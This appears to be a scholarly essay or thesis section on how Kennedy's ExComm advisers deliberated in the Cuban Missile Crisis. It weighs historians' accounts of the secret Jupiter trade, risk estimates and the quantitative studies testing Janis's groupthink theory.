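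Kim and Martín argue that the turn came because the missiles had become usable. This fits McNamara very well, since he had said on the first day that any strike had to come before that point, but it does not fit Bundy, who heard the same briefing and became more warlike. The arguments about surprise and Pearl Harbor could also explain the turn, since they had been gaining ground for two days before the CIA reported that any missiles were ready.

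### How early Kennedy decided

Cohn argues more broadly, in Nathan's volume, that Kennedy used ExComm mainly to build support for a choice he had already made. The Atlantic Fleet had begun preparing for a possible blockade on 3 October, almost two weeks before ExComm first met. At the first meeting Kennedy already asked how a blockade would deal with submarines. He told his brother and Sorensen to get the advisers to agree while the advisers still thought they were making the choice. Sorensen drafted a speech announcing a blockade and never wrote one announcing an air strike. On 21 October Kennedy declined to collect the written recommendations that his brother had asked everyone to prepare. Kenneth O'Donnell, one of Kennedy's closest aides, recalled that when he asked what would happen if the advisers could not agree, Kennedy answered, "we'll do what I want to do."

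The evidence that Kennedy preferred a blockade before 16 October is weak. The fleet's preparations made a blockade possible, but the military had also planned for air strikes and an invasion, and the planners had considered a blockade only in combination with one of these. On the first day of the crisis, Kennedy said that he would take out the missiles.

Cohn's timing also needs correcting. She writes that ExComm kept debating for at least three days after Kennedy had made up his mind, and in places she dates his order to pull the group together to the morning of 18 October. But according to Sorensen, Kennedy gave that order just after he met the Joint Chiefs, and Cohn herself dates that meeting to the 19th elsewhere. On the tape from the morning of the 18th, Kennedy describes a public announcement followed by a limited air strike. If he became firm on the 19th, the debate outlasted his decision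 by about a day and a half, and the advisers already knew which way he was leaning.

Even so, the committee spent a day and a half working out a choice already made, and Cohn is right that the early histories don't describe it this way. But the time was useful. Sorensen, who was then trying to end the argument, later thought the delay had let everyone think the blockade through much more thoroughly.

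### The debate of 27 October

The Jupiters were fifteen American missiles in Turkey, near the Soviet border. They took hours to fire, and a sniper's bullet could disable one. Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, established from government records that Eisenhower's administration agreed to supply them in 1959 and Kennedy's installed them. In August 1962 Kennedy asked the Defense Department what it could do to get them out, but did not order their removal. Turkey's government liked the missiles because they were visible and it shared control of them.

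On the evening of 26 October Khrushchev sent a private letter that suggested withdrawing the missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade. The next morning he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. ExComm met three times that day and mainly discussed whether to accept the new terms.

Kennedy thought almost from the start that he could not refuse Khrushchev's offer to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba in return for the removal of the Jupiters from Turkey. He said that the Jupiters were militarily useless and that to any rational man the offer would "look like a very fair trade". If he rejected it, he would have to explain why he was attacking Cuba to keep missiles he had wanted to remove anyway. He expected the attack to involve 500 sorties in seven days and possibly an invasion, and said that NATO's courage would disappear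 once the blood started to flow.

Nearly all the advisers who spoke opposed Kennedy on the missile trade. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, said the Turks regarded the idea as anathema. Bundy argued that the allies would think America was selling them out for its own safety. He called this reaction irrational and crazy, "but it's a terribly powerful fact." Ball was afraid even to raise the matter with the Turks, because they would take it to NATO. Thompson warned that a trade would leave Soviet planes and technicians in Cuba, and Kennedy answered that American planes and technicians would still be in Turkey. When Rusk read out a draft reply that put off everything except Cuba, Kennedy asked, "Well, isn't that really rejecting their proposal of this morning?"

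The allies would probably not have reacted as badly as Bundy thought. Bernstein reviewed the evidence for each government and concluded that the West Germans and British, and probably the Dutch, would have disliked a trade, while Canada, Belgium, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Norway would probably have welcomed one. Belgium's ambassador to NATO had privately suggested the same exchange two days before Khrushchev did. Little of this range of opinion appears in what the advisers told Kennedy.

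Several of them had also been more flexible the week before. Bundy had talked about offering the Jupiters alongside an air strike on 18 October. Welch and Blight quote minutes from 19 October in which McNamara says that the United States would at least have to give up its missile bases in Italy and Turkey. Ball reminded a colleague on the 27th that the group had recently thought such a trade might be acceptable. They disliked giving way to a public demand, although the missiles at stake were the same.

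In the afternoon, news arrived that a Soviet missile had shot down an American U-2 over Cuba. McNamara argued for disarming the Jupiters before attacking Cuba, so that the Soviets would have no reason to hit Turkey in return. Bernstein, writing before the transcript was available, knew of such a plan from later interviews and documents, but Bundy and Sorensen had both denied knowing anything about it. Welch and Blight could cite the tape, on which McNamara makes the argument at a meeting that Bundy and Sorensen attended. Their denials may have been honest, but the tape makes it difficult to trust anyone's unaided memory of the crisis.

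After the meeting, Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked those who were left why they would not accept the Soviet offer if they were prepared to give up the Jupiters anyway. Ball agreed with him. Kennedy was therefore not quite as alone as he sounded, though Johnson and Ball oddly waited until the meeting was over to make this argument.

### What ExComm agreed to send

The official reply accepted the terms of Khrushchev's first letter and left the Jupiter missiles for later talks. People later called this the "Trollope Ploy", after the novelist Anthony Trollope, whose heroines tended to mistake a small gesture for a marriage proposal. Robert Kennedy claimed the idea, but in the transcript Bundy suggests it first, in the opening minutes, and others take it up during the day.

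Welch and Blight think Thompson persuaded a reluctant Kennedy to send the letter by arguing that Khrushchev might still settle for the first offer. Stern disagrees. He hears Kennedy giving way to his advisers while repeatedly predicting that Khrushchev would "come back on Turkey". The recorded words support Stern, since Kennedy was still predicting this as he agreed to send the letter. Welch and Blight also say that events proved Kennedy's pessimism wrong, but by the time Khrushchev accepted, the Americans had made him a second, private offer, so events did not really test it.

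### The smaller meeting that evening

Most of ExComm was absent from the meeting that shaped the settlement. After the afternoon session Kennedy asked eight people into the Oval Office: his brother, Rusk, McNamara and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, Ball, Bundy, Sorensen and Thompson. Robert Kennedy was about to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and the President wanted advice on what his brother should say. Rusk suggested telling Dobrynin that there could be no public exchange, but that the President was prepared to remove the Jupiters once the Cuban crisis was over. The others quickly accepted this. The offer would lapse if the Soviets mentioned it. No tape of the meeting is known, so this account comes from people who were there.

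Rusk had spent the day opposing a trade. In History News Network, Stern attributes the change to Rusk finally recognising how determined Kennedy was. Rusk's formula also answered the objection most of the advisers had been making, since NATO could not feel betrayed by a bargain it did not know about.

Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin at 7.45 that evening. By his own record, as Bernstein quotes it, he warned that the Americans would remove the missiles if the Soviets did not. He said no deal was possible over Turkey because the decision was NATO's, but that if some time passed he was sure the matter could be "resolved satisfactorily". Khrushchev later described this as a specific promise. The hedging made it possible for Kennedy to deny a promise, and it left Khrushchev to decide whether to trust him when war was possibly two days away.

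The whole committee met again at nine o'clock and instructed the American ambassador to NATO not to hint that the United States might meet the Soviet demand. According to the minutes, Robert Kennedy summed up by saying that they would wait another day before deciding whether to accept the trade. He had offered Dobrynin a version of it about an hour earlier, and around half of the president's senior advisers did not know. Taylor and Nitze, two of the officials readiest to use force, never learned of the Dobrynin meeting, and Johnson was not told of the deal. Janis used the term "mindguards" for group members who shield a leader from unwelcome facts, but in this case the president shielded himself from his own committee by keeping the offer from some of its members.

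Kennedy also prepared a fallback. He had Rusk dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, in which the UN secretary-general, U Thant, would propose that both sides withdraw their missiles. Cordier was to pass it on only if Rusk gave a further signal. Khrushchev accepted the American terms the next morning, so Rusk never gave the signal. As far as Rusk was aware, only he, Kennedy and Cordier knew of the plan. He described it in a letter in 1987, when the other two were dead. The letter is strong evidence that Kennedy was ready to make the trade in public rather than attack, but it relies on Rusk's memory after 25 years.

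Within hours of the settlement, Kennedy telephoned three former presidents and gave them a false account of it. "We couldn't get into that deal," he told Eisenhower. The government kept the deal secret for about 25 years, and for most of that time people studied the crisis as an example of a president refusing to trade.

### Robert Kennedy's version

Much of that study relied on *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969 after his assassination. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, Stern compares the memoir with the tapes and finds it largely fictional. On 16 October Robert Kennedy said that bombing would "kill an awful lot of people", which his biographer Arthur Schlesinger quoted to show that he opposed force from the beginning. On the tape he is complaining that bombing does too little and asking for an invasion. The memoir says that Rusk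 frequently missed meetings, but he attended 19 of the 20 that were recorded. It also claims that the group spent more time in the first five days on the morality of a surprise attack than on any other question. Robert Kennedy and Ball did raise the issue, but Stern calls the claim completely untrue.

Stern's case is overwhelming on points like these, where the words are on tape. His claim that Robert Kennedy was a hawk from the first day to the last is harder to establish, because the sessions in which Kennedy is supposed to have come round to the blockade were not taped. Cohn, following the political scientist Graham Allison, says Robert Kennedy, Sorensen and McNamara all supported a blockade by 17 October. Stern denies that McNamara did, citing his later demands for a full invasion. Kim and Martín's reading falls in between. They say McNamara was still urging a broad strike on the 18th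 but argued for a blockade two days later. All three accounts could describe someone who talked differently in different meetings, or who wanted a blockade first and an invasion if it failed.

The recordings partly weaken Janis's case for ExComm as a model, which drew in part on the memoir's picture of equals reasoning together with no one in charge. But the tapes do contain open disagreement, including with the President, as Janis claimed.

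### Shared assumptions

Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, was struck by how poorly ExComm reasoned, especially about why the Soviets had put missiles in Cuba. The advisers mostly assumed that Khrushchev wanted leverage over Berlin. They said very little about whether he was trying to catch up in long-range missiles. No one suggested that he might be protecting Cuba from an American attack, although some advisers knew that the CIA had been carrying out raids on the island for a year. On 16 October, when Kennedy compared the Soviet move to putting American missiles in Turkey, someone reminded him that the United States had already done so.

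Bernstein also asks why nobody pushed for private diplomacy before a public confrontation. Bohlen recommended it in a letter of 18 October, pointing out that the other options would still be available if it failed. Rusk relayed his view to the group that day, so an outside expert did what Janis thought outside experts should do. The advisers seem to have given the idea little consideration. That same day Kennedy met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who denied that there were any missiles, and Kennedy chose not to reveal what he knew.

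In *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a paper for the American Historical Association's January meeting, Qureshi (2026) uses these criticisms against Janis. She argues that faulty premises guided ExComm throughout, above all the belief in a wider Soviet plot against West Berlin. In her account, the Soviets were responding to the Jupiters and to covert operations against Cuba. She adds that the White House punished dissent by smearing Stevenson as an appeaser.

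The first part is plausible, but she is more certain about Soviet motives than the evidence allows. Bernstein thinks the Berlin theory might be right, though poorly supported. A shared false belief also isn't necessarily groupthink. If every adviser was already thinking about Berlin on the first day, their errors were correlated, and they could have shared the belief without anyone suppressing a doubt.

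The treatment of Stevenson is closer to what Janis had in mind. Stevenson proposed trading the Jupiters in the first week, and McCone was outraged when Stevenson brought them up again on 26 October. Robert Kennedy thought him too weak to represent the country at the UN. The President defended him in private and, as O'Donnell recalled, said that nobody else had had the guts to make the argument. But the smear against Stevenson in the press came after the crisis, so it cannot have silenced anybody in October. It may have discouraged later advisers from proposing concessions, particularly as President Kennedy had secretly agreed to the trade Stevenson proposed.

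### The committee or the president

In the first week, the committee did much to produce the restraint. Kennedy at first expected to bomb Cuba. McNamara proposed the blockade as an alternative, and Ball and Thompson argued against a surprise attack in front of Kennedy. Kennedy might have chosen the blockade without them, since he worried about escalation from the start and distrusted the military. But the tapes of 16 October do not show a president who already wanted a blockade and was waiting for his advisers to agree.

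On 27 October the restraint came from Kennedy. Stern thinks the advisers' opposition even hardened his determination. Bernstein emphasises that ExComm's majorities kept shifting, which left him free to choose. The two accounts are compatible, and both depend on Kennedy not needing anyone's consent. If ExComm had voted that afternoon on trading the Jupiters, the trade would very probably have lost, even with Johnson and Ball in favour. Janis's methods encourage advisers to challenge their leader. Kennedy's advisers did so for hours, but they were arguing against the concession he went on to make.

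Kennedy's restraint was also partly an attempt to get out of a position he had helped create. He had warned in September that the United States would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba, and on the first day of the crisis he said, "Last month I should have said we don't care." His advisers never seriously considered whether he could still say so. On 18 October Kennedy and most of his advisers ruled out doing nothing, and they then argued over which kind of pressure to use.

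## How ExComm judged the risk of nuclear war

After ruling out doing nothing, Kennedy and his advisers had to compare options that could all end in nuclear war. They did this mostly by telling each other stories about how the Soviets would respond to an action, such as bombing the missile sites, and what the United States would then have to do. In *Avoiding catastrophe*, Gibson (2011) follows these stories through the tapes and argues that Kennedy could choose the blockade because the group had stopped talking about its most dangerous possible consequence.

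### Talking about the future

Gibson uses conversation analysis, the close study of how speakers take turns, interrupt and respond to each other. For his book *Talk at the Brink* (2012), he selected about five hours from more than twenty hours of tape and made new transcripts of them, according to *Book review* (Steyer and Laroche, 2013). They cover discussions of how to respond to the missiles, which ships to stop at the blockade line, and how to reply to Khrushchev's two offers.

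A dispute about the future is harder to settle than one about the past because, as Gibson points out, nobody can claim to have witnessed the future. Listeners can judge a story about it only by whether each step seems to follow from the one before, so adding or leaving out a step can change the ending. In one possible story, the blockade begins, the Soviets keep building, the missiles become ready, the Americans bomb them, and a surviving crew fires at an American city. If the Americans don't bomb the missiles, the story ends in a stand-off.

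ExComm went through its options repeatedly, usually without mentioning that someone had already told the same story or objected to it. Gibson lists five ways a danger could drop out of these discussions, none of which required anyone to hide it. A speaker could leave it out, start to mention it and stop, or describe it too vaguely to have any force. Someone could also state it clearly and have the next speaker ignore it, or others could cut the story off before its end. Robert Kennedy and Bundy both tried to bring the danger back, but their colleagues interrupted them or talked over them.

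### The blockade's missing ending

The danger was a later air strike. Almost everyone expected that the blockade alone would not remove the missiles. Meanwhile, Soviet technicians would get more of them ready, and the United States might end up bombing missiles that could be fired at its cities, perhaps by crews acting without orders. Gibson (2012) writes in *Telling, but Perhaps not Believing*, an article for his university's magazine, that the group had repeatedly described the blockade as ending this way. From 18 October, Kennedy was able to hear the blockade described without that ending.

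On 16 October General Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, told Kennedy that the missiles in Cuba could be operational within two weeks and could then fire on very little notice, according to the transcript in University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. By 19 October, analysts had judged two sites operational, with missiles on their launchers and more available for a second salvo.

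That morning General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told Kennedy that a blockade would lead "right into war". According to the transcript, *Meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he warned that the Soviets would hide the missiles in the woods and that the Americans would suffer damage if they attacked later. Kennedy asked whether some missiles might already be hidden. The question was sensible, but it shifted the conversation away from what the missiles might do and toward their location.

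The next day McNamara recommended the blockade. The minutes, reproduced in JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), record three disadvantages he listed: it would take a long time, it would cause political trouble at home, and it might make America look weaker. He did not list the risk of having to bomb missiles that were ready to fire, although on the first day he had insisted that any strike come before then. One advantage he listed was that a blockade avoided a sudden military move that could escalate to general war. So he counted escalation against the air strike but not against the blockade. Kennedy then pointed out that more missiles would become operational during a blockade, which raised part of the risk McNamara had left out.

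Minutes are weaker evidence than a tape that something went unsaid. Gibson (2022), in *Minutes of History*, compared recordings of four White House meetings with the written records and found that all the note-takers deleted and reworded what they heard, so McNamara may have said more than the minutes record. The gaps in the tapes are a bigger problem for Gibson's argument, because the advisers could have discussed the later strike thoroughly in the unrecorded sessions of 17 and 19 October.

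Kennedy hadn't forgotten the danger either. By Gibson's own account, he worried aloud about the blockade's dangers to anyone who would listen after he announced it. There is therefore stronger evidence that the group's discussions made the blockade easier to defend than that they changed what Kennedy believed.

Kim and Martín offer the main rival explanation, that the advisers turned against bombing because the missiles had become usable. Both explanations could be right if the advisers treated the risk of retaliation as a reason not to bomb now but ignored it when they considered bombing later. Suppose, for illustration, that an immediate strike had a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, and a strike a week later, with more missiles ready, had a 30 per cent chance. A blockade that ended in a strike whenever it failed would then be safer only if it failed less than one time in three,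 and the advisers expected it to fail.

But if the blockade failed, Kennedy could trade away the Jupiters instead of ordering a strike, and a week later he offered to remove them. That option made the blockade a better choice than it appeared in the advisers' own stories.

### Indecision and division

Gibson (2012), in *Turn-Taking and Geopolitics in the Making of Decisions*, finds less deliberate caution in the later decisions than historians usually do. Gibson argues that Kennedy let a Soviet tanker through the blockade more because the group could not make up its mind than out of prudence. The advisers gave reasons for not acting yet, but said little about what would follow if a ship carrying missiles got through. The ships kept moving while they talked, so putting off the decision had the effect of letting the tanker through.

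On 27 October Kennedy and his advisers told two incompatible stories about how Khrushchev would react if they answered only his first letter. According to Gibson, they mostly left the contradiction unresolved, and the advisers tried to keep Kennedy out of the decision he was about to make. That is hard to reconcile with how openly Kennedy objected that day, though the advisers did often return to their plan without answering him.

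Gibson calls the pattern "grouptalk", in which a group settles on one story without its critics ever raising an effective objection. Unlike groupthink, it can occur among people who feel free to speak. He also suggests that it may be useful, or even indispensable, in the worst situations, because a group that keeps every danger in view might never be able to act. This directly challenges Janis, whose remedies are all meant to preserve doubts. But the suggestion depends heavily on the crisis having ended well. The same habit would have been just as helpful to a group that was persuading itself to launch an air strike, and its members could not have told the two cases apart.

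### The odds that participants gave

Kennedy's estimate is the most famous. After the crisis, he told Sorensen that the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to him between one in three and even. Sorensen published this in his 1965 biography of Kennedy, after the President's death. Retellings often leave out these details. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) presents the estimate as what Kennedy believed while his advisers deliberated, and a Harvard Gazette (2007) report on a talk by Sorensen attributes the same odds to historians judging in hindsight.

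Bundy put the risk at one in 100 in *Danger and Survival*, his 1988 history of nuclear policy, published after a quarter of a century without a nuclear war. *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, a Los Angeles Times interview about the book, described him as an optimist who thought the chances of nuclear war had shrunk with each decade. *CMC at 60* (Hellman, 2022) sets Bundy's estimate beside Dillon's statement that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange."

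Nobody at the meetings seems to have put a number on the chance of nuclear war. The advisers had figures for sorties, missiles and ranges, and Kennedy had given the Joint Chiefs a casualty estimate, but published accounts of the meetings include no probability. So the group never found out whether its members' estimates differed by a factor of thirty or fifty. On 20 October Bundy and Dillon both favoured an air strike, while Kennedy chose the blockade. They may have been more willing to bomb because they thought the danger was small, or they may have later remembered the danger as small because they had been willing to bomb. An estimate written down at the time would have helped to settle this. Their recollections can't, since people forget much of a conversation within minutes, according to experiments that Gibson cites.

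The estimates may also refer to different events. Kennedy was estimating the chance that the Soviets would go to war, while Dillon was talking about a nuclear exchange. If the chance of war was between one in three and even, and one in ten such wars would have gone nuclear, the chance of nuclear war was about 3 to 5 per cent. That is much closer to Bundy's figure than Kennedy's estimate is, though Kennedy may well have thought that almost any war with the Soviets would go nuclear.

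The peaceful ending is weak evidence of who was right. The chance of peace was 99 per cent by Bundy's estimate and 50 to 67 per cent by Kennedy's. Someone who initially found the two estimates equally credible should, after learning that peace held, give Bundy's a probability of only 60 to 66 per cent.

### What the committee did not know

ExComm's members partly misunderstood the situation they were judging. American intelligence did not establish during the crisis that nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. Historians working from Soviet records have since counted about 160 on the island, roughly 100 of them for short-range weapons. The Harvard Gazette reports that former officials learned at reunions after the Cold War that the Soviets had deployed nine tactical nuclear missiles for use against an invasion force, and that commanders in Cuba could fire them without asking the Kremlin. That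 number now looks too low. During the crisis, however, Moscow sent orders forbidding the use of these weapons without its permission, though a unit that was being overrun might have fired them anyway.

This would have counted most heavily against bombing the sites and then invading, the plan that Sorensen remembered most of Kennedy's advisers urging on him. If an air strike had missed one missile, that missile could have destroyed an American city. Invading troops could have faced nuclear weapons on the beaches, and Kennedy would have been under great pressure to respond in kind. The settlement did not remove the problem immediately. In *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*, Coleman describes McCone warning Kennedy on 17 November that at least four kinds of Soviet short-range missiles were still in Cuba.

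The committee also underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba. American intelligence estimated about 10,000 during the crisis, but there were more than 40,000. With the true figure, the advisers would have had to expect a longer and bloodier invasion that killed many more Russians. Thompson had already warned about Russian deaths, and Khrushchev would have found it harder to accept these larger losses without responding. These facts hardly affected the blockade, which did not require Americans to fight anyone on the island.

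Soviet submarines affected the risk of nuclear war. The advisers knew that submarines were near Cuba, but not that some carried a nuclear torpedo. According to the magazine Nautilus, an American ship dropped depth charges to warn the submarine B-59 to surface. Two of the submarine's senior officers thought a real attack had begun and wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. A third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. According to Lock's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov's part came to light only at a reunion forty years later. The story depends heavily on one crew member's recollection, and how close the crew came to firing remains uncertain.

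If the advisers had known about the torpedoes, they could still have chosen a blockade, but forcing submarines to the surface would have looked much more dangerous. Records at the National Security Archive show that the Pentagon's senior civilians worked around the clock to keep military operations from setting off a clash by mistake. Their precautions included signals to the submarines, and on B-59 those signals nearly caused a clash.

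### When caution pays

A simple rule helps to show how much the disagreement about the odds matters. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe that a cautious option would avoid, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *c* the cost of being cautious, in the same units as the loss. Caution pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*

With *L* as 100 million deaths, the Harvard Gazette's estimate, the table shows the largest sacrifice at which caution would still be worthwhile.

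| Probability of catastrophe | Whose figure | *p* × *L* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Kennedy, upper | 50 million deaths |
| 1 in 3 | Kennedy, lower | 33 million |
| 1 in 30 | A tenth of Kennedy's lower figure | 3.3 million |
| 1 in 10 | Ten times Bundy's | 10 million |
| 1 in 100 | Bundy | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | A tenth of Bundy's | 100,000 |

The choice of probability doesn't matter for a small concession. If giving up the Jupiters meant only the loss of fifteen obsolete missiles and some embarrassment, it was worth doing even if the chance of war was one in 1,000. Stigler mentions estimates above 200 million deaths, which would double every number in the last column.

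But Bundy objected that a public trade would damage the alliance. Suppose he thought it would raise the chance of a later nuclear war, perhaps over Berlin, by one percentage point. The concession would then cause 1 million expected deaths, exactly as many as it would prevent on his own estimate of the danger. The trade would be a mistake if the danger was a tenth of his estimate, and clearly right if it was ten times his estimate. On Kennedy's figures, the trade would prevent many more expected deaths than it caused. The two men could thus have disagreed about the Jupiters on 27 October simply because they judged the danger differently, though we cannot know whether Bundy thought in October 1962 what he wrote in 1988.

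Being unsure about *p* can be a reason for caution. Suppose Bundy gave equal weight to one in 1,000, one in 100 and one in 10. The average is 3.7 per cent, not 1 per cent, because one in 10 raises it far more than one in 1,000 lowers it. The expected loss rises to 3.7 million deaths, and the trade becomes worthwhile.

The rule is harder to apply to the blockade, which was dangerous too, so *p* has to be the difference between the risks of the two options. Kennedy's estimate of one in three to even seems to describe the risk of the course he actually took. By his own figures, a confrontation at sea carried an expected loss of 33 to 50 million deaths, and it was better than living with the missiles only if he thought that would be about as deadly. He may have thought so, given his fears for Berlin, but ExComm dismissed living with the missiles without making the comparison. Stigler finds it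 sobering that a leader would start a confrontation while believing the odds were so bad. An essayist in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) would have refused even a one-in-six chance of such a disaster, including when the alternative was a certain Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, objects to treating the crisis as a matter of calculable risk. He distinguishes risk, where people can estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't, and argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev drew back because they dreaded a war that neither had ordered. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had worked out how states could use the risk of nuclear war to bargain, felt exuberant when the crisis broke because he expected Khrushchev to be humiliated. He could not understand the anxiety around the President. Katzenstein is right that a precise figure would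 have been false comfort. A rough estimate is still useful for finding out which choices depend on it, and Hellman defends imperfect models of nuclear risk for similar reasons.

### Good process or good luck

Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, traces how historians first credited the peaceful ending to brilliant crisis management, then came to see the outcome as a dangerous draw that owed much to miscalculation, late compromise and luck. Katzenstein cites two defenders of the older view, the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, who regard ExComm's meetings as models of free discussion, after which the President broke the deadlock. Katzenstein replies that Kennedy was also acting behind his advisers' backs, and that hawks and doves never reached agreement in ten days of argument.

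McNamara came to believe that both sides had "lucked out, absolutely lucked out". Hatfield's *Luck in war* contrasts this remark with Donald Rumsfeld's praise for resolve. Acheson called the outcome "plain dumb luck". McNamara's verdict is more surprising because he was criticising a policy he had helped to make, whereas Acheson had wanted an air strike and lost the argument.

The two explanations can both be true. The blockade gave Khrushchev time to retreat and kept American troops away from nuclear weapons whose existence nobody in the room had confirmed. Choosing an option that can still be reversed protects a group against dangers it doesn't know about, so ExComm deserves some credit for avoiding those weapons. It deserves less credit for how the B-59 incident ended, which depended on which officers were aboard the submarine.

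To separate skill from luck, historians would need to know what would have happened if events had gone slightly differently. The most important question is what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had not backed down on 28 October. Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, thinks Kennedy would more likely than not have called for an invasion, because American politicians had spent years competing to sound anti-communist. If so, the peace depended on Khrushchev giving way in time. Rusk's letter about the statement prepared for U Thant suggests Kennedy might not have invaded. An order or note from that weekend setting out Kennedy's next step would be much better evidence than either. Soviet records could also help by showing whether Khrushchev had decided to withdraw before he learned of the private offer on the Jupiters.

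How much credit ExComm's discussions deserve also depends on where the danger came from. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* describes how both leaders lost some control once their forces left peacetime routines for the field, while each still assumed that the other's units were acting on orders. If most of the dangerous moments came from local commanders and were unknown in Washington, better discussion among the advisers could not have prevented them directly. It could only have reduced the number of ships and aircraft in contact with Soviet forces, or the time they spent there. The discussions deserve much more credit if most of the dangerous moments came from proposals that someone in the room talked the President out of.

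Other crises might help too, though nuclear crises this severe are rare. Using Kennedy's lower estimate of the risk, the chance of surviving three such crises is about 30 per cent, while using Bundy's it is 97 per cent. Hellman thinks the world would have to be extremely lucky to survive more than a few.

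## Studies that score many past crises

To look beyond single famous crises, several researchers have scored many decisions on the same questions and compared the scores. Most were testing Janis's theory that a group's circumstances lead it to seek agreement, which causes symptoms of groupthink, then defects in decision-making, and finally a bad outcome. Janis developed the theory from a handful of cases that he already regarded as successes or failures, so those cases could hardly be used to test it.

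### How the scoring works

A coder reads histories, memoirs and official reports about a decision, then fills in a form with questions such as whether the group consulted experts. Haney's (1997) book on how presidents organise their advisers in a crisis includes a coding form. If the coder finds four of the seven defects on Janis's list, the decision scores four. Someone also scores the outcome, and the researchers calculate how closely the two sets of scores are related. They often report this as a correlation, which is 1 if the scores rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises.

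The scores are of little use unless different coders reach similar ones. Esser's review of groupthink research, *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998), tabulates 17 case studies, so readers can compare how different people scored the same event. The psychologist Bertram Raven found six of the eight symptoms in the Watergate cover-up and Janis found seven, but they agreed about only five. Moorhead and two colleagues found all eight in NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986. Esser, working from the same official report, found five, so they also agreed about five. If each analyst had ticked the same number of symptoms at random, they would have agreed about as often. With only eight symptoms per event, the comparison is rough, but it suggests that these analysts reached the same verdict without agreeing much on the evidence for it.

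Some researchers applied stricter rules. Hensley and Griffin studied a university's decision to build a gymnasium on part of the site of the 1970 Kent State shootings. They required two examples of each symptom, used no example twice, and dropped evidence from one source if another source disputed it. Esser and Lindoerfer counted 88 statements in the Challenger report and found that twice as many pointed towards groupthink as away from it, and that the proportion rose during the last day before the launch. But Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, pointed out that the rise might show only a group settling on a decision. Esser and Lindoerfer also had no comparison group, as they acknowledged, so a successful launch might have left a similar record.

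### Process and outcome

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested the theory's claim that defective decision-making leads to bad outcomes. They scored the decisions of American presidents and their advisers in 19 crises between 1947 and 1973 for the seven defects. Each crisis also had separate scores for its effects on American interests and on the level of international conflict. Crises with more defects tended to end worse by both measures.

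This is some of the best evidence that process matters, but it does not show that groupthink caused the defects. A group can neglect experts or contingency plans because its members are rushed or badly informed. The sample is also only 19 cases, so a correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8. With that few cases, researchers would normally rule out chance only if the correlation were at least about 0.46.

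Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, repeated the test on 31 decisions made from 1975 to 1993. They asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the outcomes and coded the process themselves from case studies. They used regression, a method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. A group's structure and its handling of information were both linked to how good the outcomes were. Stress and lack of time mattered very little, either for the outcome or for how well the group handled information. They expanded their research into a book in 2010.

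Because outside experts rated the outcomes, the coders' own opinions of how a decision turned out were not part of the outcome score. But the coders knew how each crisis ended, which could have influenced how they scored the process.

Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, studied 30 business teams that faced impending crises and found no link between defects in decision-making and performance. The symptoms of groupthink fell into two clusters. Teams with more of one cluster performed better, while teams with more of the other performed slightly worse, though the second relationship was too weak to rule out chance. One possible reason for the difference from presidential crises is that a team that has to carry out its own plan benefits from confidence and unity, whereas a president's advisers mostly hand their plan to someone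 else. It is therefore risky to apply a result about presidents to other kinds of committee.

### The dispute over the missile crisis

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, criticized the 19-crisis study in the journal that had published it. He concentrated on the missile crisis, which he considered the best understood and most thoroughly documented of the 19 cases. He argued that the study had relied on sources that now looked incomplete, and he challenged both its conclusions and its criteria for a good process. He knew the new evidence well, having introduced the ExComm transcripts with Blight two years earlier. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, which covered only that case.

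Coders could easily disagree about ExComm. One of the seven defects is failing to prepare for setbacks. Kennedy prepared a fallback, the statement for U Thant, but only he, Rusk and Cordier knew about it. A coder has to decide whether a contingency plan counts if almost none of the committee's members had heard of it. Another defect is failing to reconsider rejected options. Kennedy heard the case for an air strike again after choosing the blockade, but the advisers never returned to the option of living with the missiles. A lenient coder could find almost no defects in the tapes, while a strict one could find four or five.

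In the same year, the psychologist Clark McCauley suggested a way round part of this problem by splitting the crisis into two decisions. In his view, the advisers fell into groupthink when they quickly agreed on a tough military response, but not when they carefully considered what form that response should take. A single score for the whole crisis would combine a hasty decision with a careful one.

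To see how much one case could change the result, suppose that the 19 crises averaged three defects, with a standard deviation of two, and that the correlation between defects and bad outcomes was 0.6. Suppose also that the missile crisis was originally coded as having no defects and had an outcome one standard deviation better than average. If a strict coder gave it five defects instead, the correlation would fall to about 0.49, which would still be unlikely to arise by chance. If a second success were recoded in the same way, the correlation would be about 0.38, and chance would be a reasonable explanation.

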